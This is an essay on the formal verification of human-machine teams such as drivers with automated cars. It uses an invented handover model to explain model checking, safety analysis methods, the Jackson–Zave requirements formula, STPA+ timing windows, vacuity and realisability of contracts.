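# Formal Verification of Human-Machine Teams: Which Design Errors It Misses and How to Define a Better Design Model

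## What model-based verification does when a person is part of the system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check whether a design behaves as its makers intend. It had its first big successes in computer hardware, and since the 1990s researchers have also applied it to human-machine teams, such as a pilot with an autopilot or a nurse with an infusion pump. In these teams the person and the machine share control, and either can cause an accident by acting on a wrong assumption about what the other is doing.

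Formal verification is appealing because a proof covers every possible run of a system, while road tests and simulations only sample what can happen. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023), two researchers at the aerospace company Raytheon Technologies, cite a prediction that an autonomous car would have to drive billions of miles before its safety record gave much statistical confidence. But a proof applies only to a design model, a formal description of the machine, the people who work with it and their surroundings, which somebody has to write first. Wang and Pinto regard the machine as the easier part to describe, since engineers are designing it anyway. The surroundings take more work, and people are much harder still, because so much of what drives their behaviour resists formal description.

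### A model small enough to check by hand

A hypothetical car drives itself on motorways, but its driver must take over when it nears the limit of what it can handle. The car sounds an alert and waits for the driver to answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Time moves in five-second steps. The driver has two steps to answer, and then the automation switches itself off.

A state-transition model of this car is a list of states, a starting state and a list of permitted moves. The car starts in Auto.

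| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | The car drives and there is no alert | Auto, Alert 1 |
| Alert 1 | The car drives, the alert has begun, no answer yet | Alert 2, Driver |
| Alert 2 | The car drives, the alert goes on, still no answer | Driver, Nobody |
| Driver | The driver has answered and has control | Driver, Auto |
| Nobody | The automation is off and the driver has not answered | Nobody, Driver |

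A safety property is a statement that some bad thing never happens. Here, the property is that the car never enters the state Nobody. Engineers usually write such properties in a temporal logic, a notation for how states may follow one another. In one common version, this property is written AG ¬Nobody, which means that on every path, at every step, the car is not in Nobody.

We can check the property by hand by starting with Auto and repeatedly adding every state one move away. After the first move, we have Auto and Alert 1. The second move adds Alert 2 and Driver. The third adds Nobody, so the property fails. The route Auto, Alert 1, Alert 2, Nobody is a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run that breaks the property. In model checking, a program does this same search over all the states a model can reach.

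The counterexample suggests a repair. Suppose that if the driver does not respond in Alert 2, the car brakes to a standstill and enters a new state, Stopped, where it stays until the driver takes over. The search now finds only Auto, Alert 1, Alert 2, Driver and Stopped. The state Nobody is unreachable, so the property holds for every run of any length, including runs that no tester would have thought to try.

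Real models are much bigger. Thirty yes-or-no variables allow more than a billion combinations, and *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) lists this "state explosion" among the main limits of model checking. The paper describes theorem proving as the alternative, in which an analyst guides a proof from axioms with the help of software. Theorem proving avoids state explosion in principle, but it requires a lot of expert labour and, because a person guides the proof, is less likely to reveal behaviour that nobody anticipated.

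Engineers can also keep the size down by verifying a system piece by piece. They give each component a contract, which consists of an assumption about everything around it and a guarantee about its own behavior that holds whenever the assumption does. For the original car, which cannot stop itself, the contract could be that the car never enters Nobody as long as the driver always answers before the second step of the alert ends. Under that assumption, the move from Alert 2 to Nobody drops out of the model and the car passes. The repaired car passes the same check whatever the driver does, but for the original, someone still has to show, by experiment or some other means, that real drivers meet the assumption.

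*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a similar gap in a model of a pilot working with an aircraft system that includes machine learning. The analysis used AGREE, a tool for checking assume-guarantee contracts, which returned a two-step counterexample. At both steps, the sensor in use was unreliable and the pilot gave a neutral response to the system's assessment. The design had no safe course of action unless the pilot agreed or disagreed.

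### Adding faults to the model

So far, everything in the invented car has worked perfectly. Analysts use model-based safety analysis (MBSA) to study what happens when parts break. They express the design as a formal model, add faults, and have a computer check whether the safety properties still hold.

*Defining and Reasoning about Model-based Safety Analysis* (Sun, Fleming and Milich, 2021), a review for NASA, defines model-based safety analysis (MBSA) so that it must be able to show that a system stays safe when components fail. Proving that a fault-free car never enters Nobody is formal verification of a safety property, but it is not yet MBSA under this definition. For each fault, the analyst must work out what triggers it, what it does to its own component and how the effect spreads to the rest of the system.

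In the invented car, if the command to brake can get lost, the repaired model can again move from Alert 2 to Nobody, and the checker returns a counterexample that needs one fault and one silent driver. A dead loudspeaker does no harm to the repaired car, which already handles a silent driver. But the version with the contract fails, because the driver can't answer an alert they can't hear. The checker will only find this failure if the analyst has made the driver's answer depend on the loudspeaker. If the assumption is just "the driver answers in time", the proof still succeeds after the fault is added.

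Sun and colleagues name three prominent MBSA languages and cite a judgement from 2015 that only these had matured beyond research prototypes. They differ in how the faults relate to the original design:

- AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, has an extension for errors called EMV2. The engineer writes a separate fault model that follows an explicit design model component by component, and defines by hand the paths along which faults spread.
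- AltaRica puts normal and faulty behaviour into the same description of each component. This is the most flexible arrangement, and it leaves the most modelling decisions to the safety engineer.
- HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) describes how failures arise and travel and leaves normal behaviour out, which makes it awkward for faults whose effect depends on what the system was doing at the time.

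Analyses that use the same modeling language can still use different methods. *AADL-Based safety analysis using formal methods applied to aircraft digital systems* presents another AADL extension, which adds faults directly to the model of normal system behavior and uses a model checker to determine how they spread and which combinations lead to a system failure.

None of these languages supplies the properties. Sun and colleagues treat hazard identification as an input to MBSA from earlier work, not as part of MBSA itself. They also find that most MBSA research models component failures. A driver who has misunderstood the car is not a failed component in the ordinary sense. According to Wang and Pinto, safety analysis has traditionally included the operator only as someone who might rescue the situation after a hazard has appeared.

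### How a person gets into the model

The simplest choice is to treat the person as an unconstrained input, free to do anything the controls allow at any moment. The driver of the invented car is modeled this way and can answer or stay silent at every step. The checker then explores every sequence of button presses, so the method is good at finding traps in the machine itself. Bolton and colleagues describe a check on an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein. Three messages on the top line of its display indicated that medicine was flowing, and the property to be checked was that one of them appears if and only if the pump is infusing. The property failed because pressing a function key could replace the top line with a different message while medicine was still flowing.

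The check does not establish whether that display would mislead a nurse. Bolton and colleagues make this point about the whole family of interface analyses. The models don't include what operators know or expect, so a violation shows only a condition in which confusion might arise. The invented car shows a second limitation. A driver modelled as free to do anything may ignore the alert forever, so any design that depends on the driver's help will fail the check. That may be the right verdict for a car, but it is not much use for an aircraft that needs a pilot to land it.

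The analyst can instead limit the person to a set of expected behaviours, usually in the form of a task model, which breaks a goal such as "respond to the traffic light" into smaller activities and finally into single actions. Bolton and colleagues illustrate this with a driver, a simple cruise control and a road that has a merging lane halfway along and a traffic light at the end. The property was that the car is never at the intersection, unstopped, while the light is red. It failed, and the counterexample is worth following:

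1. The driver reaches the desired speed and switches on the cruise control.
2. Another car merges, and the driver accelerates to get ahead of it and stays at the higher speed.
3. The light turns red and the driver lifts off the accelerator.
4. The car slows to the cruise speed, holds it, and runs the light.

Each action is part of the driver's normal task, and nothing in the car has broken. The danger comes from the combination, which neither a model of the cruise control alone nor a list of component faults would reveal. A plain task model leaves out anything people do beyond the actions it lists, unless the analyst deliberately adds errors to it.

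A more ambitious option is to model the person's goals, beliefs and attention, and the rules that turn them into actions. Bolton and colleagues recount an analysis of a cash machine in which the simulated customer had a main goal, getting cash, and lesser ones, such as getting the card back. The rules allowed the customer to stop once the main goal was met. A theorem prover found a run in which the customer takes the money and leaves the card behind. The analysts changed the machine so that it returns the card before it pays out, and proved that this removed the problem. Because the error followed from the rules and was not written into the model beforehand, the analysis also showed why it happened.

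The equivalent in the invented car is a variable for what the driver believes. Suppose a drowsy driver presses the button only to stop the noise. The model moves to Driver, and "never Nobody" remains true, though no one is steering. Without the belief variable, the model has no state that distinguishes this driver from an attentive one. Some researchers go further and compare the operator's whole mental model of the machine with the machine itself. Others use logics of belief. Wang and Pinto report that one of these logics reproduced the investigators' conclusion that, just before Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, the pilots believed none of the signals on their displays.

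Models of cognition are harder to build than task models and probably harder to check, although Bolton and colleagues knew of no study that had compared the two. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) addresses this with a method that automatically learns a small finite-state approximation of a cognitive architecture, which is a program that simulates human thinking. The method then simulates the person and the machine together to find counterexamples, and uses them to correct both the approximation and the control strategy.

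Wang and Pinto's comparison of twelve formal models suggests how patchy the field was in 2023. Five could handle timing, three could be used to reason about a person's beliefs, one could handle probability, and none came with an integrated set of tools. Some of this has been changing. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), on robots that help people dress, cites work that models service robots and the people around them as hybrid automata, which are state machines that also contain continuous quantities. The cited work uses statistical model checking to assess whether missions succeed safely. *Plenty to FRET About* also notes that an existing set of requirement patterns for mobile robots does not explicitly capture the human team member.

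### Verification, validation and hazard analysis

Verification means showing that a model or product satisfies its stated properties. Validation means showing that the properties and the model are the right ones for the real system and its use. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) repeats Barry Boehm's version of the distinction, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" The repaired car has been verified, since the Nobody state is unreachable, but its validation has hardly begun. Validation must still establish whether ten seconds is long enough for someone who has been reading, whether a button press shows that the driver is ready to steer, and whether a standstill on a motorway is safe.

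Even an exhaustive search of the state space will not answer those questions. Bolton and colleagues warn that an invalid model can produce problems that the real system does not have and miss ones that it does. They also note that a few research groups can partly check their formal models by running them as working prototypes, having people use them, and comparing what those people do with what the task model predicted.

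Analysts use hazard analysis to decide which properties to check, and the most relevant method here is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set it out in four steps. First, the analyst names the losses to prevent, such as injury, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. For the invented car, one hazard is that it moves with no one in control. Second, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of controllers (the driver, the automation) that send commands to a controlled process (the moving car) and get feedback from it. The diagram is not an executable model, and it does not presume that anyone obeys a command. Third, the analyst looks for four kinds of unsafe control action: a needed command is missing, a command causes a hazard by being given, it comes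 too early, too late or out of order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. An example is "The automation hands over control while the driver is not ready." Fourth, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about, and would probably find the case of the driver who pressed the button to stop the noise. STPA leaves the design model for someone else to write, and Sun and Fleming (2022), in *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*, set out to fill that gap with an extension called STPA+.

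## Why a correct proof can leave an unsafe design

The gap that Sun and Fleming want to fill follows from a short argument about what a proof is:

1. A proof relates a model to a property, under assumptions.
2. Nothing in the proof shows that the property rules out the hazard.
3. Nothing in the proof shows that the model contains every dangerous situation.
4. So a proof alone cannot establish that the real system is safe.

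The word "alone" limits the conclusion, which does not establish how often a design with a correct proof is still dangerous, or whether any other method does better.

### The formula of Jackson and Zave

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, and it has a compact way of writing this argument. Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which engineers are going to build, from the environment in which it will work. For a lift controller, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors and the passengers. Three descriptions then need to fit together:

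- R, the requirement, is a condition on the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about. An example is that the lift comes when someone presses the button.
- E, the domain assumptions, are conditions on the environment that hold whatever the machine does. An example is that the lift starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor being on and set to "up".
- S, the specification, says what the machine must do at its boundary with the environment. It mentions only things that both sides share, such as a switch the machine can turn or a sensor it can read.

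The formula is E, S ⊢ R, meaning that R can be deduced from E and S. Jackson distinguishes this from the implication E ∧ S ⇒ R, which would be one more claim about the environment. In a deduction, E must already contain every assumption about the environment that the argument relies on.

Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, dates their first joint paper on it to 1992 and its mature version to 1997. In *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023), Godfrey, Berry and Trefler teach it to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

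In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde applies the formula to a car whose software releases the handbrake. The software reads one variable, motor.Regime, and sets another, handBrakeCtrl, but it can't observe the motor or the brake directly.

- R: if the motor speeds up, the handbrake releases.
- S: if motor.Regime is "up", the software sets handBrakeCtrl to "off".
- E: motor.Regime is "up" exactly when the motor speeds up, and the handbrake releases exactly when handBrakeCtrl is "off".

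If the motor speeds up, then motor.Regime is "up" (by E), so the software sets handBrakeCtrl to "off" (by S). The handbrake then releases (by E), as R requires.

The driver wants the brake to come off when they want to start, and at no other time. Proving that the design does this requires more assumptions, including that the motor speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator. The longer deduction is as correct as the short one, but this assumption is false. When the air conditioner starts on a hot day, the motor speeds up and the handbrake comes off without the driver touching the pedal, even though no component has failed and the software has met its specification.

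Here E was false. R can also be the wrong requirement, and the machine that engineers build may not satisfy S. The deduction from S and E to R remains valid in all three cases. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, derives four checks from the formula. The two verification checks are whether the program satisfies S and whether S and E together imply R. The two validation checks are whether the engineers have found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant domain properties. A computer could in principle do the verification checks, but the validation checks require judgements about the world, on which competent people may disagree.

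Easterbrook gives the example of a rule that reverse thrust should work only when an aircraft is moving on the runway. The software detects this from the wheels, assuming that they turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. In 1993 a Lufthansa aircraft touched down lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw, the computer failed to detect the landing, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died. Easterbrook counts the failure to detect the landing as a major factor among several.

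### What a proof relates

Leveson (2020) argued in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* that formal verification can show only that two formal models, one of the design and one of the property, are consistent with each other. Leveson concluded that it "cannot be used as a validation of acceptable safety" (quoted in Sun and Fleming).

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, reaches a similar view while asking how to admit AI-generated work into safety-critical engineering. Checking is sound only relative to a formalisation, and it doesn't establish that the formalisation is faithful to the requirement. Tan therefore relies on proof or engineering evidence to show that the checker is sound, but leaves people to judge whether the formalisation is faithful, and their recorded approval doesn't by itself prove that it is. In Tan's trial on part of an aircraft wing, an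 AI-written design program passed all 23 automatic checks. The later stress figures also looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that they had converged as the calculation was refined, so Tan's procedure sent those criteria to an engineer instead of counting them as passed.

A model can also satisfy its property for bad reasons. Butka (2015), in *Advanced Verification Methods for Safety-Critical Airborne Electronic Hardware*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists ways hardware can still be wrong after a tool has proved its property. The property may misdescribe the requirement. The analysis may have too many constraints, so that it excludes things that really happen, or too few, so that the result depends on states the device can never be in. The report is about circuits and is not FAA policy, but the same errors can occur with a model of a car or a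 pilot.

The invented car is easy to over-constrain. If we also assume that no alert ever begins, the original car passes the check without any repair, since it can only stay in Auto. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any claim can be proved from them. Van Lamsweerde's version of the formula therefore requires all the statements to be consistent with each other.

The best reply for formal methods is that to prove something, a team must at least state its assumptions. A team that tests a handbrake on a cool day also assumes that nothing except the accelerator speeds up the motor, but nobody has to write that down. To complete a proof, the team must write it down, and a mechanic can then read it and object. I think this is a real advantage. Another example is the contract for the original car, which depends on the driver always answering in time.

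But the deduction only exposes assumptions that can be stated in the model's terms. Jackson wants each basic term to have a designation, which is an informal statement of what it refers to in the world. Van Lamsweerde says that people often neglect this part of formalisation. In the invented car, "the driver has answered" could mean that the driver has pressed a button or that the driver has understood the situation, and the proof is valid with either meaning.

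### Whether the property rules out the hazard

People describe hazards in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them into mathematical properties. Butka points out that a proof doesn't verify this translation. Leveson thinks most of the danger lies in the requirements, and the blogger egdaylight quotes Leveson as writing in a column that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. This section relies only on the weaker claim that a proof can be correct even when the property it proves is the wrong one. The repaired car is already an example, if a car standing still in a motorway lane is a hazard.

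Defenders of formal methods can answer that model checking is a good way to find wrong requirements. A pilot or a nurse can read a counterexample and say that the design is at fault, or that the events in it are harmless and the property was too strict. Berry argues in *Formal Methods* that requirements engineering is the best place to use formal methods, and suggests that they help most when the person using them knows least about the problem domain. But somebody still has to judge the result, and *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research, finds that validating requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the domain.

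Counterexamples also reveal when a property is too strict, because the check fails, but not when it is too weak, because the check passes. Weak properties are therefore the greater concern for safety. Suppose an engineer specifies that the automation never switches off during the first step of an alert. The original car satisfies this property because it waits until the end of the second step to switch off. The checker reports success, even though the car then carries on with nobody in control.

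As a partial remedy, Butka recommends running simulations alongside the proofs, partly to confirm that the proved properties are the correct ones, and investigating any disagreement between the two. Tan points to FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into temporal logic, as an aid to faithful translation but not a proof of it.

It can be hard to know what requirements to write for a human-machine team. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, calls the lack of clear requirements for new kinds of autonomous system a significant bottleneck for verification. It adds that coordination between a system and its operator may introduce new sources of failure. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project page from the US Naval Postgraduate School, says that no current methods link system-level safety goals to requirements that software can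 verify, particularly for human-machine teams. That is probably too strong, since Sun and Fleming cite work that used STPA to define safety properties from a hazard, but it suggests that nobody has a routine way of making that link.

### Whether the model contains every dangerous situation

Engineers can treat a computer as a formal system because other engineers built it to behave like one, but Jackson argues that any general statement about the physical environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. For example, Easterbrook imagines mice that stow away in an aircraft's wheel compartment and use the wheels for exercise during the flight. Analysts can't list every exception, so they have to judge which ones carry enough risk to matter.

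The machine can also change its own environment. E has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is in use, and Jackson lists human habits and skills as notoriously hard to predict. A driver who has answered the same alert fifty times may start to press the button without looking up. An assumption about drivers that was true in the trials would then be false a year later, even though the car has not changed.

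Formal methods do offer a systematic way to look for missing situations. In obstacle analysis, which van Lamsweerde helped to develop, the analyst negates an assumption and uses known facts about the domain to find conditions that would make the negation true. The analyst then looks for the causes of those conditions until domain experts can judge how likely and how serious each cause is. In the handbrake example, the negation is that the motor speeds up while the driver isn't pressing the accelerator, and one cause of this is the air conditioner. But the analysis can find that cause only if someone has recorded that air conditioners speed up the motor, and van Lamsweerde concedes that air conditioning seems totally unrelated to handbrakes.

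Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, have broader doubts about relying on model-based techniques alone. These techniques depend on engineers knowing the requirements from the start and being able to break them down into properties of components. Sifakis and Harel find this unrealistic even for complex systems that aren't autonomous, since engineers usually build those by modifying older ones. Autonomous systems add further difficulties because their surroundings are unpredictable and nobody can fully explain their machine-learning components. Their interactions can also fail even when each system behaves correctly. For example, four cars that reach a four-way stop together can wait for one another forever if each strictly obeys the right-of-way rule.

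Sifakis and Harel conclude that formal verification of an autonomous system's global properties is not feasible, partly because many verification problems become undecidable when the number of components is arbitrary. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every case of it. This objection differs from the numbered argument, which applies even when a proof succeeds. It also has less force for one pilot and one aircraft, where the number of components is fixed.

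I think the strongest point in favour of proofs is that the other methods need validation too. Sifakis and Harel regard simulation and testing as the only realistic way to assess a whole autonomous system, but they note that existing testing theory also relies on models and would need far more powerful ones. They are no more hopeful about risk analysis, in which they include STPA, and they cite a list of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, in nine categories. Tan adds that statistical acceptance depends on sampling assumptions, and that a person's approval gives the work authority but doesn't make it correct.

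So the need for validation is not a good reason to replace proofs with another method. More importantly, the methods fail in different ways. A proof can't go beyond its model, while a test on a real road can run into a situation that nobody thought of. Even random tests in simulation can help. Butka describes hardware that worked after one reset but malfunctioned if a second reset followed immediately. A random test found this case, which neither the designers nor the verification team had thought of as a problem.

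### How much the conclusion settles

The critics have not given up on proof. Butka still wants model checking for the most critical aircraft hardware, where the hardware suits it. Sifakis and Harel favour a hybrid design that combines model-based and machine-learning components. They pair it with "relative verification", in which engineers verify the parts without AI while assuming that the AI parts are correct. In the formula, the correctness of the AI parts moves into E. Someone then has to define "correct" for those parts, and Sifakis and Harel expect the definition to be probabilistic.

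An exchange of letters after Leveson's column also narrowed the disagreement. The column had said that a National Academies report proposed building a software architecture first and generating the requirements later. The report's editors, Daniel Jackson, Millett and Thomas, replied that it called for safety requirements to shape the design and for engineers to have a reasoned argument for safety in mind as they build. Leveson reread the report and apologised for the mistake. Both sides want safety reasoning to come before the finished design, and STPA+ is one attempt to describe how to do this.

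### STPA+ and the kinds of undetected design error

Sun and Fleming see two weaknesses in ordinary STPA. The analyst has to redraw an existing design as a control structure, and the drawing may not match the design model. STPA also helps less with finding the causes of unsafe control actions than with finding the actions themselves. STPA+ is meant to produce the design directly.

It starts from the behaviour that should achieve the function and avoid the hazard, and works backwards to the controller in three steps, each aimed at one way of leaving out a dangerous situation:

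1. To avoid wrong safety constraints, the designer turns the function and the hazard into constraints on behaviour, including when it may start and stop.
2. To avoid a badly constrained process model, the designer works out what the controlled process can really do, and records the assumptions behind each limit.
3. To avoid an inadequate controller, the designer starts from a general template of the decisions that any controller has to make and the ways they can become unsafe.

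The results correspond roughly to R, E and S. At the third step, a controller that can't cope should make the proof fail if R and E are right. The flaw goes undetected when the model also leaves out the situation the controller can't handle, such as a delay or a change in traffic halfway through a decision.

STPA+ deals only with hazards that arise without a component failing, like the handbrake that releases on a hot day. Sun and Fleming leave component faults to MBSA. This division is sensible, but some hazards need both a fault and a misunderstanding. If the loudspeaker in the invented car fails, the outcome depends on what the driver believes, and an analyst using either method could easily leave that case to the other.

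Two more sources of error need separate treatment when people are involved. The first is a wrong model of the operator. Van Lamsweerde calls assumptions "expectations" when they prescribe behaviour the machine cannot enforce, and notes that they may require special measures, such as written procedures for people to follow. In STPA+, a person can be the controller or part of the controlled process, so mistakes about people may occur in any of the three steps. The second source is a built system that differs from the model. STPA+ ends with a design, and the formula doesn't cover a machine that fails to satisfy S.

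| Kind of undetected design error | Where it enters the formula | Example in the invented car |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong safety constraint | R | "Never Nobody" holds while the car stands still in a motorway lane |
| Wrong model of the process or its surroundings | E | The model lets the car stop within five seconds, but the road is icy |
| Inadequate controller | S, with a gap in E that hides it | The car has no response to traffic that closes in during a handover, and the model has no traffic |
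| Wrong model of the operator | The part of E about people | The driver presses the button to stop the noise and isn't ready to steer |
| Built system differs from the model | The machine does not satisfy S | The installed software still switches the automation off when it should brake |

Some mistakes fit more than one row. Van Lamsweerde offers two repairs for the handbrake. The engineers could correct the rule so that it ignores the motor speeding up because of the air conditioner, which treats the error as a wrong model of the car. Or they could give the driver a button instead of relying on the motor, which treats the error as a poor way of finding out what the driver wants.

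## Safety constraints that do not capture the hazard

A safety constraint is wrong when a design can satisfy it and still allow the hazard. It may forbid only some of the dangerous behaviour, or it may concern something other than the hazard. Either way, the design passes the check, and the engineers never see a counterexample that might have alerted them.

Sun and Fleming think that engineers mostly write constraints on the path of a behaviour, such as a minimum height above the ground for a descending aircraft, and don't specify when the behaviour should start or stop. The first step of STPA+, which they call Method 1, is a way to avoid this omission, though they give no figures for how common it is.

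### Constraints on when a behaviour starts and stops

In Method 1, the designer describes what the controlled process does as an "output behaviour" with a start time, a stop time and a path in between. A constraint on the path is a performance constraint. For the start time, the designer divides the time ahead into three kinds of window:

- In the must-start window (mst), the behaviour has to start before the window ends, or the hazard will follow.
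- In the must-not-start window (nst), starting the behaviour causes the hazard immediately.
- In the can-start window (cst), it is safe either to start or to wait.

A behaviour that hasn't started can't cause harm, so the danger of waiting must come from what the system is already doing, which Sun and Fleming call the in-behaviour. For a car about to merge into traffic, the in-behaviour is driving along the merge lane, and its performance constraint is a minimum distance from the end of the lane. The must-start window closes when the car would break that constraint. The must-not-start window depends on the performance constraint of the merge itself and covers the times when there is no safe gap in the traffic.

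The designer finds the windows for stopping in the same way, from the constraints on the merge and on the behaviour that follows it. For example, a merge must not stop while the car straddles two lanes, because the car can't drive on safely from there.

With T as the time up to the end of the must-start window, and ST as the permitted start times, the formulas are:

cst = T ∩ ¬(mst ∪ nst)

ST ⊆ (mst ∪ cst) ∩ ¬nst

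### A merge with invented numbers

Suppose a car will be too close to the end of its merge lane at 8 seconds, and its must-start window runs from 5 to 8 seconds. There is no safe gap before 2 or after 6 seconds. These numbers are invented.

| Time | In the must-start window? | In the must-not-start window? | May the merge start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 s | No | Yes | No |
| 2 to 5 s | No | No | Yes, but it can wait |
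| 5 to 6 s | Yes | No | Yes, and this is the last chance |
| 6 to 8 s | Yes | Yes | No |

The must-start and must-not-start windows together cover 0 to 2 seconds and 5 to 8 seconds, so the can-start window is 2 to 5 seconds. Adding the must-start window gives 2 to 8 seconds, and removing the times with no gap leaves a permitted start of 2 to 6 seconds.

The second formula needs brackets, which Sun and Fleming omit. If a reader takes the intersection first, as one would multiply before adding, the permitted start becomes 2 to 8 seconds, and the car is allowed to merge at 7 seconds, when there is no gap. With the brackets, the formula reduces to T with the must-not-start times removed. The opening of the must-start window therefore marks when waiting stops being safe, but has no effect on which starts are permitted.

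If the gap closes at 4 seconds instead of 6, the formula gives a can-start window of 2 to 4 seconds. By definition, it should be safe for a car to wait through that window, but a car that does so is not allowed to start at any later time. Sun and Fleming do say that a controller has to handle the conflict that arises when the must-start window lies entirely inside the must-not-start window. The designer still has to look for this conflict, because the formula's answer looks normal.

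Suppose an engineer's safety property requires only that every vehicle in the main lane be at least 30 metres away when the merge starts. At 7 seconds, a vehicle is 40 metres behind and gaining 15 metres every second, and the merge takes 3 seconds. A design that starts the merge at 7 seconds passes the check, although the vehicle behind would gain 45 metres during the merge, more than the 40-metre gap. Starting at 6 seconds, when the same vehicle was 55 metres behind, would have left a 10-metre gap.

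A stricter property requires the car to stay at least 10 metres from other vehicles throughout the merge. This design violates it. But another design, which waits for the next gap at 10 seconds, satisfies it even though the car comes too close to the end of the lane at 8 seconds, before it starts merging.

One remedy is to include time in the definition of a safe distance. Cone, Wu and Lee compare definitions of "well clear", the separation that an uncrewed aircraft must keep from others, in *Detect-and-Avoid Alerting Performance for High-Speed UAS and Non-Cooperative Aircraft*. The existing definition combines 4,000 feet of projected horizontal distance and 450 feet of height with a 35-second threshold on "modified tau", a rough measure of the time left before two aircraft get too close. For converging aircraft, modified tau equals (r² − D²) / (r × v), where r is the current distance, D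 is a distance threshold and v is the closing speed. In the invented merge, with D set to 10 metres, modified tau is about 3.5 seconds at the 6-second mark and 2.5 seconds at the 7-second mark. The merge takes 3 seconds, so a 3-second threshold would allow it to start at 6 seconds but not at 7.

However, a definition that uses only distance can work if another requirement covers time. One candidate that Cone and colleagues tested was a cylinder with a radius of 2,200 feet. In simulations where the radar had a range of at least 6 nautical miles, an average of 58 seconds passed between the first alert that called for a manoeuvre and the loss of separation. The required average was 55 seconds. The alerting software projected both aircraft up to 60 seconds ahead, so it accounted for time, which the definition left out. The simulations did not include pilots' reactions or sensor errors.

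Regulators also write constraints on timing. Under UN rules for driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, even after the driver confirms a manoeuvre the system has proposed, the system must not start it unless the target lane is clear and the reason for the manoeuvre still exists, among other conditions. Above 10 km/h, once drivers have had their hands off the wheel for five seconds, or up to ten if the system can confirm that they are still watching the road, it must tell them to put their hands back on.

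### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

A car that never merges satisfies the property "if the merge starts, it starts between 2 and 6 seconds". The property holds vacuously, meaning only because its trigger never occurs. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of a rule that an acknowledgement must follow every request, written AG(req ⇒ AF ack). Any system that never gets a request passes. The paper quotes IBM researchers who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. They also reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

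To test for vacuity, a tool can replace "AF ack" with "false" and run the check again. The new property means that no request ever occurs, so if it holds, the original property holds whether or not requests are acknowledged. For the merge, the same replacement produces the property "the merge never starts".

This simple test works when the replaced part appears only once in the formula. When it appears several times, adding an irrelevant variable to the model could change the answer under older definitions of vacuity. Gurfinkel and Chechik propose a definition that avoids this. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes vacuity checking as a standard step in commercial model checkers. But a property can pass the test and still be too weak. The 30-metre rule is not vacuous, because the car does merge, but the rule still allows the merge at 7 seconds.

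Requirements can also make each other vacuous before anyone has built a model. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, give this pair:

- If someone presses a button for more than 5 seconds, an assist function does not stay off for more than 10 seconds.
- Nobody ever presses the button for more than 3 seconds.

A system can satisfy both requirements, so they are consistent, but the rule about the assist function never takes effect. Post and colleagues ran an automatic check for this problem, called vacuity, on more than 200 requirements for ten components from Bosch car projects. They found one vacuity, showed that eight components had none, and could not analyse the remaining component. They expect manual reviews to resolve most vacuities, but say that only an automatic check can give certainty.

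Consistency is a weak test because the requirements only have to be compatible in some circumstances. Realisability is stronger. A contract is realisable if a component can always respond to any input that the assumptions allow, in a way that meets the guarantees and leaves it able to respond again. Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, express this with the idea of a viable state:

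Viable(s) = ∀i. A(s, i) ⇒ ∃s′. G(s, i, s′) ∧ Viable(s′)

Here, s is the current state, i is an input, A is the assumption, G is the guarantee and s′ is the next state. The contract is realisable if at least one permitted starting state is viable.

Gacek and colleagues saw the need for this check after a class exercise. Six teams of graduate students wrote contracts for the parts of a microwave oven's software and used AGREE to prove three safety requirements for the whole system. All six teams completed the proofs, but only one had written contracts that anyone could implement. Another team required the remaining cooking time to fall while the oven was cooking, and to stay the same while the keypad was enabled and nobody was pressing a button. These contracts contradict each other if the oven is cooking with the keypad enabled and no button pressed, and any property follows from a contradiction.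 Even a variable with the wrong type can make false properties provable. An early version of AGREE checked for consistency but missed the error, because the contracts are compatible in other situations.

Professional engineers made similar mistakes. For an infusion pump, the English requirement set an upper limit on the flow rate during a serious alarm. The formal version specified an exact rate, which could conflict with a rule that the flow is zero in two of the pump's modes. In a flight-control system, one requirement set a signal's gain to 1 if a data link failed, and another set it to 0 if the link reported that the component controlling the gain had failed. The engineers had left out the assumption that a failed link would not send such a report. Across the oven, the pump and the flight-control system, the tool found 7 of 20 component models unrealisable and timed out on 2, and checking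 realisability is undecidable in general.

Checking realisability also exposes the conflict in the merge. The requirements "start before 8 seconds" and "never start without a gap" are consistent because both can be met when traffic has a gap, but they are unrealisable because dense traffic may have none. The designer could assume that a gap always appears, but verification would then not cover the dangerous case where none does. The alternative is to let the car do something else, such as stop before the end of the lane, and to check that for hazards too.

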